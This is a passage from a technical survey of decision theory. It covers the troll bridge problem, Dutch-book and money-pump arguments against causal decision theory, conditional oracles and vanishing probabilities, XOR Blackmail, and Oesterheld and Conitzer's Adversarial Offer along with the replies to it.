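The agent now has a conditional expectation of −10 for crossing, so it stays. It would have been sensible to weigh the risk instead. If its credence in the bridge blowing up were 0.001, crossing would be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. But the agent has become certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it would refuse even if the penalty were only a millionth of a unit.

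Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also treats an exploratory crossing as a bad reason. A similar proof then works for an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly. An agent using logical induction might cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, and then discover the proof and stop. But dropping these rules brings back the five-and-ten problem. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so an agent that can prove it won't take the $10 can also prove that taking it would be worthless.

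One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses only after proving that crossing is good must have proved its own logic consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. The reply compares the agent to a chess player, who should work out what a move would lead to before deciding whether it is foolish. If she starts by assuming that only a fool would make the move, and that a fool would play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move solely because of those assumptions.

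Demski takes the problem as strong evidence against choosing directly by conditional expectations. He thinks an agent can cross the bridge if it chooses by separate causal expectations, even if these always agree with its conditional ones. The second step of the proof shows why. A proof of S fixes the conditional expectation of crossing at −10, but it doesn't by itself fix the causal expectation. The agent might still have chosen to cross because crossing looked better, so the proof no longer shows that the troll would blow up the bridge.

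## Small bets and limiting probabilities

The two-stage book assumes that a small enough bet does not change the agent's choice. Attempts to extend the book to acts the agent gives credence zero assume that the value of such an act is the limit of its values as a positive credence in it approaches zero. Either assumption can fail without the other.

### Bets that break a tie

If the best act beats the next best by a margin m, side bets that change each act's expectation by less than m/2 cannot change which act is best. In Newcomb's problem the causal margin is $1,000, so the agent still takes both boxes if her bets change each causal expectation by less than $500. At a tie the margin is zero, so a one-cent bet can make either act the unique best.

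A causal agent is most likely to be unsure of her choice when her acts are tied. If one act is clearly better, she can usually work out that she will perform it. Small bets are then harmless, but her credence that she will perform the other act falls to zero, so the bookie can't sell her a certificate on it.

In Death in Damascus, with survival worth 1 and free travel, the agent settles at credence 0.5 in staying, where the two cities tie. Suppose she also holds a ticket that pays 0.02 if she stays. At credence 0.5, staying now has a causal expectation of 0.52 and fleeing 0.5, so an agent who just chose the option with the higher expectation would stay for certain. On Joyce's account, she treats her new preference as evidence about where Death is, and her credence in staying rises only until the cities tie again. With credence x in staying, they tie when 1 − x + 0.02 = x, or x = 0.51. The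 bet therefore breaks the tie at 0.5 but raises her settled credence in staying by only 0.01.

Certificate B doesn't even do that. It pays 0.5 − U if she stays, and the causal expectation of U is then 1 − x, so each copy of B adds x − 0.5 to the causal expectation of staying. If she holds s copies, and nobody has yet offered to buy them back, staying exceeds fleeing by

(1 − x) + s(x − 0.5) − x = (s − 2)(x − 0.5).

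At x = 0.5 this difference is zero, so staying and fleeing are tied however many certificates she holds. With one certificate the tie is stable, because leaning towards staying makes fleeing look better, as it did before. With three, leaning towards staying makes staying look better, and she could end up certain to stay. The bookie therefore needs to keep the bet small, but one certificate is small enough. His later offer to buy it back adds the same amount to the value of each city, so the tie remains.

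An evidential agent is also indifferent between the cities, but because B raises her expectation of staying, even a hundredth of a certificate would determine her choice.

The argument still has a gap, because CDT doesn't determine what an agent does when her options are tied. If she breaks ties by habit, and holding a certificate changes the habit, her act credence could change even though B favours neither city. Demski stipulates that it doesn't change, comparing his bookie to the traders in other money-pump arguments, who can exchange anything for anything without side effects. This seems fair, since a causal decision theorist would need some reason to think that an agent whose credence stays the same is impossible.

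### The robot and the cosmic ray

In a standard example where causal and conditional expectations differ, a robot gets 0 for going left, −10 for going right, and 1,000 less if a cosmic ray hits it. Alex Appel applied Demski's 2019 version of the Dutch-book argument to this example. As the robot chooses, the bookie sells it a bet for 1 that pays 12 if it goes right and no ray has hit it. He plans to buy the bet back for 0.5 once the robot has gone right and suspects a ray. But the bet gives the robot a reason to go right, so it doesn't suspect a ray, keeps the bet, and finishes about 12 − 1 − 10 = 1 ahead.

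Lowering the payout doesn't make the plan work. If the payout is 11 or less, the robot goes left and has no use for the bet. Appel concluded that the method worked against Death in Damascus but not when the two expectations differ.

Demski's first reply used much smaller sums. He put the chance of a ray at one in a million and the chance that the robot goes right as a random experiment at one in a billion. If a ray always sends the robot right, the robot's credence in a ray, given that it goes right, is about 1,000/1,001, or 0.999. Before the choice, the robot agrees to lose 0.01 if it goes right and to receive 0.02 if it goes right and a ray has hit it. Given that it goes right, this deal is worth 0.02 × 0.999 − 0.01, or about 0.01, as Demski said. As the robot chooses, Demski offers it 0.001 if it goes right, in return for 0.02 if it goes right and a ray has hit it. This is also a good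 deal by the robot's causal expectations, since 0.02 × 0.000001 is almost nothing. With both deals, the robot loses 0.009 if it goes right and nothing if it goes left.

Demski wanted the robot to lose on both paths, so he turned to the ticket that costs a millionth and pays 2 if the robot goes right and a ray has hit it. His figure for the loss, nine tenths of a millionth, holds only on the left path. On the right path, the robot would refuse his price for reversing the ticket, and no price it would accept would produce a loss. Before the choice, the ticket is worth 2 × P(right and ray). If the robot goes right, promising the same payoff has a causal cost of 2 × P(ray), which is at least as large. The bookie would therefore have to pay at least as much to reverse the ticket as he could have charged for it.

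Certificate B fixes this. The causal expectation of going right is −10 − 1,000 × 0.000001 = −10.001, and the conditional expectation is about −1,009. If the robot goes right, B therefore pays it 999.999 if a ray has hit it and costs it 0.001 otherwise. B is worth about 0.001 before the choice, but at the choice its causal expectation is zero on either path. The bookie can sell it for 0.0008 and buy it back for 0.0004, so the robot loses more than 400 times as much as on Demski's ticket. A bet affects the choice through what it adds to the expectation of each act, which may be nothing even if the payoff is large. B can pay almost 1,000, but it doesn't tempt the robot to go right because the expectation of doing so is still −10.001.

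The calculation assumes that the robot completes the resale even when a ray has hit it. If the ray sends it to the right before it can sell B, it keeps B and collects nearly 1,000. The chance of this is worth 0.001, more than the 0.0004 the robot otherwise loses, so Mennen's objection about slips applies here in full.

### Probabilities below every positive number

For an act of credence zero, making the bet smaller is no help, because there is no conditional expectation to write into it. Popper functions supply one by taking conditional probability as basic. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, list four rules for C(A | D), the probability of A given D:

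1. Every claim has probability 1 given itself.
2. Given any condition that isn't treated as impossible, probabilities obey the usual rules for finitely many claims.
3. C(A and B | D) = C(A | D) × C(B | A and D).
4. If two claims each have probability 1 given the other, either can replace the other as a condition.

The third rule replaces the ratio formula's division with multiplication. Let A be the claim that the agent takes one box, B the claim that the opaque box is full, and D something she already knows. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, the rule requires that 0 = 0 × C(B | A and D), which holds for any value of C(B | A and D) from 0 to 1.

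Another approach gives the act an infinitesimal credence, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. If her credence in taking one box is the infinitesimal ε, her credence in taking it and finding it full can be 0.99ε, so the ratio is 0.99. Brickhill and Horsten prove that for every Popper function there is an infinitesimal-valued probability that gives every possibility a positive value and differs from the Popper function by at most an infinitesimal. The converse also holds. Infinitesimals therefore don't remove the freedom that Popper's rules leave, since someone still has to choose between 0.99ε and 0.01ε.

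Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* compares Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities with a third method, an ordered list of probability assignments. To condition on an event, one drops every assignment on the list that gives it probability zero. With finitely many states, such lists are equivalent to infinitesimal probabilities for comparing expected values, but with infinitely many states infinitesimals can express more. Even with two states, lists can express preferences that Popper functions can't. For example, an agent may think one state very slightly more likely than the other, and so prefer to bet on it when the prizes are equal, but switch if the other prize is larger by any amount. Such a weak preference could break the tie in Damascus, but even the smallest real bet would override it.

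None of these methods makes the two-stage book work. If the agent has infinitesimal credence ε in taking one box, the gap between her two expectations is infinitesimally close to 980,000, so the certificate is worth about 980,000ε to her, which is less than any real fraction of a cent. The bookie now knows what to write on the certificate, but he still can't charge her a positive real price for it.

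### Conditional oracles

When an act's expected utility is undefined, an evidential agent's prediction about her own choice can determine what she does. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent in Newcomb's problem who is certain that she will take one box. She can't condition on taking both, so she takes one. If she had been certain that she would take both, she would have done so for the same reason. The paper credits Spohn with the point that an extreme enough prior can make such an agent do anything. It also interprets Eells's defence of two-boxing, and a similar proposal by Richard Jeffrey, as ways of pushing her credence in taking one box to zero.

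Jessica Taylor's conditional oracles exclude some of these self-fulfilling certainties. She starts with a finite set of programs, each of which outputs 0 or 1 and may query an oracle. A query tests whether the probability that one program outputs 1, given that another does, is above or below some number. Since the programs may be agents that act on the answers, the answers must be accurate about behaviour that they help to produce. Taylor therefore considers probability distributions over complete lists of answers. She calls a distribution fully mixed if it gives every possible list a positive probability.

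An agent that consults a fully mixed oracle performs each act with positive probability, provided that some list leads it to each act. All its conditional expectations are then defined. For other distributions, Taylor fills in the missing answers by taking limits of answers that are accurate about fully mixed ones. She calls a distribution reflective if it is accurate about itself in this extended sense, and proves three main results:

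- For fully mixed distributions, the extended sense of accuracy agrees with the ordinary one.
- An answer that is accurate in the extended sense is also accurate in the ordinary sense whenever the condition has positive probability.
- A reflective distribution always exists.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with a fully mixed oracle sometimes takes each bill, so the oracle is accurate only if it answers that the $10 bill is better. This answer holds for every distribution in the approximating sequence and in the limit. Taylor proves that with any reflective distribution the agent takes the $10 with probability 1. Certainty of taking the $5 is no longer self-fulfilling, because the oracle's answer must also be accurate when the agent has a small chance of taking the $10.

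The method is less reliable when an agent makes its choice in stages. Taylor's version for three acts succeeds with bills of $5, $10 and $15, but she later noted a case in which it fails. Suppose the first stage can take 0 or pass control to the second, which can take 1/2 or 1. Both stages share the same goal, so the first should pass and the second should take 1. But if, in the approximating sequence, nine in ten of the second stage's slips towards 1 coincide with a slip by the first stage towards 0, the expected payoff given that the second stage chooses 1 is only 0.1. The second stage therefore goes on choosing 1/2. The correlation between the slips determines the choice in the limit even though the slips become ever rarer.

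*An environment for studying counterfactuals* rejects this approach. It calls exploration "a hack" and holds that good decisions shouldn't require a trembling hand. On that view, the right theory would work with whatever uncertainty the agent naturally has.

### Different slips, different limits

The robot's case shows how much the choice of sequence can matter. Suppose it is nearly certain to go left but might go right by an ordinary slip or because a ray has hit it. Let ordinary slips have probability e and ray-induced slips e². Its credence in a ray, given that it goes right, is e² / (e + e²) = e / (1 + e), which approaches 0 as e does. If the two probabilities are swapped, this credence is 1 / (1 + e), which approaches 1.

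| e | Value of going right, ordinary slips commoner | Value of going right, rays commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −100.9 | −919.1 |
| 0.01 | −19.9 | −1,000.1 |
| 0.001 | −11.0 | −1,009.0 |
| Limit | −10 | −1,010 |

In both columns the credence in going right is e + e², which falls to zero as e does. If rays instead caused a fixed share of the slips, the limit could lie anywhere between the two columns' limits. So taking a limit doesn't determine a value until someone specifies which accidents are rarer.

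The causal expectation of going right approaches −10 in both columns, because the chance of a ray approaches zero in each. The two expectations therefore agree in the limit only if ordinary slips are more common.

Here the robot goes left whichever limit it uses. In Newcomb's problem, the limit can change the choice. Suppose an agent is nearly certain to take both boxes but might take only one by a slip. If the predictor foresees most such slips, the conditional expectation of taking one box approaches 990,000. If most slips are random twitches that the predictor misses, he has almost certainly prepared for her to take both. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.01, and the limit is 10,000. Taking both is worth 11,000, so an evidential agent would abandon her plan to take both if she used the first limit and keep to it if she used the second.

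Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, assumes that only the agent's decision about how to randomize influences the act, which would settle the matter. Rays could not then cause slips, and slips would carry no information beyond that decision. He admits that this is the hardest of his assumptions to accept, and tries to support it by arguing from learning that an agent's causal expectations should not be open to systematic correction.

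Demski's example is a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before choosing. The agent always gets 0, but a causal agent's expectation for each move settles at 1/2. If she could decline to play and receive 1/4, she would keep playing because she expects 1/2. An agent who learned from these results would correct her expectations, but she can't learn this way about a move she has stopped making. Demski calls this the major caveat to his argument.

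### XOR Blackmail

Demski illustrates the caveat with XOR Blackmail, where an evidential and a causal agent can both forecast correctly and still act differently. In an early version by Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that trades shares has credence 0.004 in a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly sends it a message asking for $100 million. He sends the message only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both.

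Once the message has arrived, paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal, and refusing is a sure sign that there is one. An evidential agent therefore compares a loss of 100 with a loss of 150, and pays. A causal agent reasons that paying can't affect whether there is a scandal, and refuses. Suppose each agent knows what it will do.

| Losses in millions of dollars | If it pays | If it refuses |
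|---|---|---|
| Evidential agent, certain to pay | 100 | 150 |
| Causal agent, certain to refuse | 250 | 150 |

The evidential agent expects to lose 100 and the causal agent expects to lose 150, and both are right. (Demski writes that both expect to escape the disaster, but a refuser who has the message in hand should expect the scandal. His argument requires only that both forecasts be right.) The agents disagree about paying. Because the causal agent never pays, a bookie can't sell it a certificate on that act, and it will never learn what happens when it pays, however often the problem is repeated.

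Correct forecasts also don't show which agent is doing better. Before any message arrives, an agent disposed to refuse expects to lose 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. An agent disposed to pay expects to lose the same $0.6 million plus 0.996 × 100 = $99.6 million, for a total of $100.2 million.

One could try to force agreement by giving the causal agent a small chance of paying and letting that chance shrink. If the researcher foresees when the agent will slip and pay, the conditional loss from paying approaches 100, so the causal figure of 250 looks wrong. If he doesn't foresee the slips, he sends the message because he expects a refusal, and the conditional loss approaches 250. An evidential agent using the second limit would also refuse. Demski considers requiring causal agents to be limits of agents who sometimes slip, but says the argument would need an independent reason for this requirement.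 He thinks XOR Blackmail calls for choosing a policy in advance, so he doesn't accept it as a counterexample to his view. The later *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* keeps causal expectations equal to conditional ones in real situations but doesn't compute them from the conditional ones, so the two may differ in some hypothetical cases.

### Leaving the slips unranked

Game theorists face a similar problem when a player must plan for positions that she is certain the game won't reach. In a trembling-hand equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, each player's strategy must remain a best reply along at least one sequence in which the probability of the others' mistakes shrinks to zero. If we applied the same test to an agent's own slips in Newcomb's problem, certainty of either act would pass, because two-boxing is best when the predictor misses the slips and one-boxing is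 best when he foresees them.

Marciano Siniscalchi's structural rationality also uses vanishing probabilities, but doesn't select a particular sequence of them. *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi 2022) introduced it so that experimenters could test what players believe about positions they don't expect to reach. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi 2026) extends it to decisions in general. The agent starts with beliefs conditional on each event she might observe, including events of prior probability zero. She prefers one option to another only if the first eventually has the higher expected utility along every sequence of positive probabilities that converges to those beliefs.

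Siniscalchi's example is a car maker in the early 2000s that is virtually certain neither battery cars nor fuel-cell cars will work. The firm won't do any research that costs it money, however large the possible profit. If a subsidy covers the whole cost, the firm prefers researching either technology to doing nothing. An event like the success of battery cars is "implausible", meaning that the firm won't risk any loss for a prize that depends on it but would accept the prize for free. A causal agent who is certain to take both boxes could treat a certificate on taking one box the same way.

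The firm may be unable to say which technology is the better gamble. Siniscalchi gives one sequence in which the chance of battery cars working shrinks like 1/k and that of fuel-cell cars like 1/k², and another with the rates swapped. If the profits are equal, batteries are better along the first sequence and fuel cells along the second, so the firm has no preference between them. It still has none if the profit from batteries doubles, although it prefers the doubled profit to the original.

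These preferences also violate the usual continuity axiom, under which a small enough chance of something better can't reverse a preference. The firm prefers $2 if battery cars work to $1 if they work. But the second option becomes better if it also includes any chance, however small, of receiving $1 whether or not the cars work. Siniscalchi proves that, as measured by a set of axioms, his rule is the smallest departure from expected utility that still reveals an agent's beliefs after implausible events. His preferences leave two options incomparable when the agent's conditional beliefs don't determine how likely one implausible event is relative to another, whereas lexicographic preferences, which rank options by the ordered lists that Halpern describes, never do.

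Siniscalchi's theory concerns uncertain events, not the agent's own choices, but one can extend it to slips. The robot would still prefer going left, since 0 is greater than every limit from −10 to −1,010. An agent certain to take both boxes would compare 11,000 with a limit anywhere from 10,000 to 990,000, and would have no preference between her acts. She could avoid this by starting with a belief about the opaque box conditional on taking one box, but then she would be assuming the missing number.

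## A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who takes money from a causal agent by offering her two boxes at a fixed price. He profits because he can partly predict which one she will pick. He sells her no bets on her own acts, so the scheme avoids the problem that such a bet is worthless to her once she is certain that she won't perform the act.

### The Adversarial Offer

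A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he expected her not to take. The buyer and seller both believe that his prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer values each dollar equally and cannot choose at random.

| The seller predicted that she would take | Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds |
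|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | nothing | $3 |
| Box 2 | $3 | nothing |
| Neither | $3 | $3 |

If she buys a box, then with probability 0.75 the seller predicted it and left that box empty. Her expected payoff conditional on buying is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an agent who follows EDT does not buy.

An agent who follows CDT uses her unconditional credences about the boxes, since she can't change their contents. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. Her credence that box 1 is full is p₀ + p₂, and her credence that box 2 is full is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The causal expectation of buying the corresponding box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so under CDT she should buy a box.

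Once she has paid, she values the box at $0.75, as the seller does, because her purchase is evidence of what he predicted. With a thousand such buyers, he can expect to collect $1,000 and pay out about $750.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent can at least say that taking one box would have left her $1,000 poorer. A buyer who opens an empty box can't say this, because she would have been a dollar better off if she had walked away. Oesterheld and Conitzer stress that the loss is voluntary. Someone could always reward people for following a different theory, so no theory makes its followers the most money in every problem, but such rewards don't make anyone give up money that she could have kept. Someone who favours one-boxing might still follow CDT in practice because she never expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, but a seller who can make $0.25 per customer has a motive to seek out causal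 agents and make them this offer.

### Paying to avoid the offer

If the seller predicted perfectly, the Adversarial Offer alone would guarantee the buyer a loss. He is right only three times in four, so she sometimes gains $2. Since she regrets her purchase as soon as she makes it, he might try to secure his profit by letting her return the box for a fee, say $0.10. She would accept, because she would get back $0.90 for a box that she now values at $0.75. But a sophisticated chooser foresees on Tuesday morning that she would return any box she bought. Buying would only cost her $0.10, so she buys nothing.

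Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the extra stage before the offer. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he will cancel the offer if she pays him $0.20. He hasn't tried to predict whether she will pay, and she cannot commit on Monday to a choice for Tuesday.

She knows that if she refuses to pay, she will buy a box on Tuesday, though she may not know which one. On Monday she treats that purchase like any other future event and values it at −$0.25, as an outside observer would. Paying $0.20 is better, so CDT recommends it. Her foresight, which protected her from the return fee, here leads her to pay. She then loses $0.20 whatever the boxes contain, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

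The loss depends on her using CDT on Tuesday. If she followed EDT on Monday but knew that she would follow CDT the next day, she would still expect to lose $0.25 and would still pay. If she followed CDT on Monday and knew that she would follow EDT on Tuesday, she would expect to buy nothing and would not pay. The seller doesn't need to bluff, because he expects to make $0.25 if she refuses and would prefer that she refuse.

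The seller seems to break the rule that a bookie must not know more than the agent, since he knows what he predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer remove this advantage by having a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed. Their argument still requires someone to predict the buyer, while Demski's bookie needs no predictor of his own.

The expected loss from the single offer shows that causal agents do badly on average against such a seller, and that he has a reason to seek them out. It doesn't show that CDT contradicts itself, because the two theories differ on which expectation should guide a choice. A causal decision theorist can say that the purchase was worth at least $0.50 by the right measure. But the $0.20 is a loss on any measure, which is why Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a Dutch book more convincing. Unlike the expected loss, though, the sure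 loss takes two decisions, so it counts against CDT only if a theory of choice should be judged by the combined result of the choices it recommends over time.

### Can the buyer be unpredictable?

The seller can profit even if he is right less than 75 per cent of the time, which matters because a causal decision theorist might deny that anyone could predict her that well. He knows that a causal buyer will take one of the boxes, so he would be right half the time by guessing at random. If he is right with probability 1/2 + ε, he can replace the $3 with a prize z. At least one box then looks worth buying to her if z/2 is more than $1, and he profits on average if (1/2 − ε) × z is less than $1. Any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) meets both conditions. At 51 per cent accuracy, for example, he could offer $2.02. At least one box would look worth $1.01 or more to her, and he would expect to pay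 out about $0.99.

People are this predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Rock-paper-scissors has a similar structure, and Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost. A defender of CDT could insist that a predictable person isn't really following the theory, but then no deterministic computer program could follow it either, because a seller who has the program's code can predict it perfectly. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that conclusion unsatisfactory.

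The buyer can do better if she has a coin whose fall the seller can't predict. Suppose he has put $3 in one box. If she tosses the coin to choose a box, she finds the money half the time and gains $0.50 on average. But CDT never requires her to toss it. The causal expectation of a coin toss between two boxes is the average of their expectations, so tossing is never better than choosing the better box, and is equally good only when the boxes are tied. A causal agent can break ties alphabetically without violating the theory, and remains predictable if she does. If box 1 always held an extra cent, the boxes might not be tied at all.

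Some causal agents might toss a coin whenever their options are tied. The seller could leave both boxes empty when he predicts a toss, since the decision to toss is as predictable as any other. But a buyer who suspects that he has predicted a toss will think both boxes are probably empty and keep her dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the seller watch her. If he sees her toss a coin, he removes any money from the boxes before she opens one. Tossing now causes her to lose about $1 if she buys, so CDT rules it out and she picks a box without tossing. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that noticing a coin toss is less realistic than predicting a choice.

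Ahmed's Dicing with Death, an earlier argument against CDT, adds a coin to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, the agent can let the coin choose her city, and Death can't foresee how it will land. If her life is worth 10, the coin has a causal expectation of 5 minus the fee. The causal expectations of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and CDT never recommends paying. Ahmed thinks she should obviously pay for an even chance of survival, since Death will almost certainly find her otherwise. Lu replies in *On Dicing with Death* that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death can foresee every human choice but not a coin toss, and that trying to supply one weakens the intuition in favour of paying. This objection has less force against the Adversarial Offer, because the seller needs only a slight edge in predicting the buyer, which takes no uncanny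 ability.

### Is the case relevant?

A defender of CDT might accept that the offer is possible but deny that a decision theory should have to handle it. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to complaining that someone has tested a car underwater. They admit they have little to say in reply, but doubt that many decision theorists will like the defence. The offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, the case that is supposed to show CDT's advantage over EDT. And if CDT doesn't apply to agents whom others can predict, those agents still need another theory.

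A defender of causal decision theory (CDT) could instead accept that CDT applies here and deny that Dutch books matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility are themselves Dutch-book arguments. They think it would be odd to accept such arguments for expected utility but reject them against CDT, although someone might accept expected utility for other reasons.

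### What changes between Monday and Tuesday?

A more specific defence is that causal agents, like evidential agents, see a choice differently at different times. Suppose Newcomb's predictor will scan the agent's brain at noon and fill the opaque box accordingly. Before noon, a causal agent would pay to commit herself to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in it. After noon she would take both boxes, and few people count this change against CDT.

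Evidential agents change their minds in a similar way if both boxes are transparent. Before she looks, an agent who follows EDT would pay to commit to taking one box, because the commitment is evidence that the million is there. Once she has seen what the boxes hold, her choice gives her no further evidence about their contents, so she takes both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in each of these examples an event separates the two standpoints. At noon the causal agent loses her influence over the box. When the evidential agent looks inside, her act stops being evidence about the contents. No such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday in the opt-out case. The seller made his prediction on Sunday, so the buyer cannot affect it on either day, and she learns nothing new overnight. Her valuation changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

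A causal decision theorist could answer that something does change, because on Tuesday the choice becomes the buyer's to make. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defends CDT in this way, arguing that an agent controls only her present act and should treat her future acts like those of another person. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma can each act rationally and still do worse than if they had both cooperated, and the same can happen to an agent's earlier and later selves. But on Tuesday the buyer gains control over her purchase and no more control over the boxes than she had before. An evidential agent who gained the same control would still value the purchase at −$0.25.

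Evidential agents can also be certain to end up with less money than they could have had. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow imagines an agent who plays a version of Newcomb's problem on behalf of an orphan, Oliver. She must take box L or box M. Box L holds $100 and box M $110 if the predictor foresaw that she would take L, and they hold $0 and $10 if he foresaw M. He is right 90 per cent of the time, so by EDT L is worth $90 and M is worth $20. Oliver can see inside the boxes and wants to tell her what they hold. If she listens, she will take M, because she will know that it holds $10 more than L. At present she values taking M at only $20, so she would rather give up $60 of Oliver's money to keep him quiet and take L, which she values at $90 − $60 = $30. Yet whatever the boxes hold, Oliver would have been $70 better off if she had listened and taken M.

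This isn't a Dutch book, since Oliver will probably still end up with $40. It also fits Oesterheld and Conitzer's distinction, because hearing what the boxes hold would be an event of the relevant kind. But that distinction matters a great deal, because if choosing a course that is certain to turn out worse than an available alternative were enough to refute a theory, EDT would fail as well. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, likewise describes a problem spread over time in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He doubts that such comparisons prove much, since for almost any two theories, one can find cases that favour each. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) claims more generally that, under the assumptions about knowledge that support the charges of inconsistency over time against EDT and CDT, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates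 faces a similar charge.

Oesterheld and Conitzer urge caution about arguments that involve several decisions, and say philosophers need to study further what such arguments can prove. They add that anyone who sets these arguments aside must still deal with the original Adversarial Offer, which involves only one decision.

### Two selves with the same preferences

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer reaches a similar conclusion without treating every sure loss as a sign of irrationality. In one example, adapted from Ahmed, a transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and otherwise a debt of $50. After she has taken one box or both, but before she looks inside, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that he was right wins her $25 or loses her $75, and betting that he was wrong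 wins her $75 or loses her $25.

| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that he was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet that he was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

Whichever option the buyer takes, she will bet that the seller predicted it correctly, because he usually does. If she starts with credence 0.5 that the opaque box holds $50, taking it alone has a causal expectation of −$25, while taking both boxes is certain to lose her $15. She therefore takes both, though she could have guaranteed herself $25.

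Spencer sees nothing irrational in this, because the agent's earlier and later selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. Taking both boxes is better by $10 according to her credences at the start, however she bets later. Betting on the predictor is better by $30 according to her credences after she has acted, whichever boxes she took. Gallow gives a similar defence of causal agents who pay to change a choice they have just made, and calls their loss an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons.

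A version of Gallow's case appears in a comment on Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. A perfect predictor foresees which of three boxes the agent will end up with and leaves it empty. The predictor puts $100 in the next box in the cycle and a bill for $100 in the one after that. The agent takes a box and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. If her credence that she will keep her first box is x, the causal expectation is 100x − 100 for keeping it and 100x − 60 for swapping. Under CDT she should swap, so she pays $60 for an empty box when she could have kept an empty box for nothing. Schwarz, who generally defends CDT against such objections, agrees that she must swap if the predictor can foresee how her indecision will end, and calls the case "still worrying".

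This defence doesn't cover another of Spencer's examples, Two Rooms. An agent who enters the first room gets $35. In the second room she may take an envelope that holds $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, that hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put the whole $100 in B if he foresaw that she would take A, and in A if he foresaw that she would take B. If he foresaw that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The causal expectations of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more. This exceeds the envelope's $40, so a causal agent in the second room takes a box. Before choosing a room, she knows that she would do this and that the box would probably be empty. In one of Spencer's calculations, with a predictor who is often wrong, she values the second room at $26, so she takes the $35, although she could have entered the second room and taken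 the envelope.

Spencer's objection rests on what he calls the Guaranteed Principle: a rational agent should prefer a decision where she knows that some option would bring her a given sum to one where she knows that every option would bring her less. This is because a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. The principle doesn't apply to someone who expects to choose badly, since she may have good reason to avoid having tempting options. Spencer accepts that an agent who knows she will follow CDT is right to choose the first room. Her mistake is her disposition to take a box in the second.

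The opt-out case has the same structure. On Tuesday the buyer could keep her dollar by refusing both boxes, while paying on Monday leaves her $0.20 worse off whatever happens. Suppose she has credence 0.5 that the seller predicted box 1 and 0.5 that he predicted box 2, and keeps these credences overnight. Her possible courses of action then have the following causal expectations.

| | By her Monday credences | By her Tuesday credences |
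|---|---|---|
| Pay to opt out | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Refuse, then buy either box | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Refuse, then buy nothing | 0 | 0 |

Her two selves rank these courses in the same order, with paying last, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. She pays because on Monday she evaluates refusing without assuming which box she will buy, and she expects the seller to have predicted whichever one she buys. Spencer's conclusion therefore requires a sure loss that an agent could escape just by expecting to choose rationally later.

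### A cautious causal agent

Solomon (2025) replies in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that CDT recommends a box in Spencer's second room only to agents who are indifferent to risk. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, an agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the probability, and the agent has credence 0.5 that the predictor foresaw the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Then each box is worth (0.75² + 0.25²) × 50 = $31.25 to her, which is less than the $40 in the envelope. She expects to take the envelope, so she enters the second room.

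Solomon notes that she would still take a box if she were confident enough that the predictor had foreseen the envelope. Solomon also concedes that causal decision theorists can't use the reply against Two Rooms if they think this kind of risk aversion is irrational.

Solomon doesn't discuss the Adversarial Offer, but the same calculation shows that caution gives only limited protection there. If the buyer squares her probabilities and thinks each box equally likely to hold the $3, a box is worth 0.5² × 3 = $0.75 to her and she refuses. A seller who is right 90 per cent of the time can then raise the prize to $5. There is still at least one box that she thinks is at least 50 per cent likely to be full. That box is worth at least 0.5² × 5 = $1.25 to her, so she buys it, and the seller expects to pay out only $0.50. Any accuracy above 75 per cent would let him set a prize that gets her to buy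 and leaves him with an expected profit.

Her caution then makes opting out more expensive. On Monday she thinks the box she buys will be full with probability 0.1, so she values the purchase at 0.1² × 5 − 1 = −$0.95. She would therefore pay up to $0.95 to avoid Tuesday's offer, while a risk-neutral buyer would pay up to $0.50.

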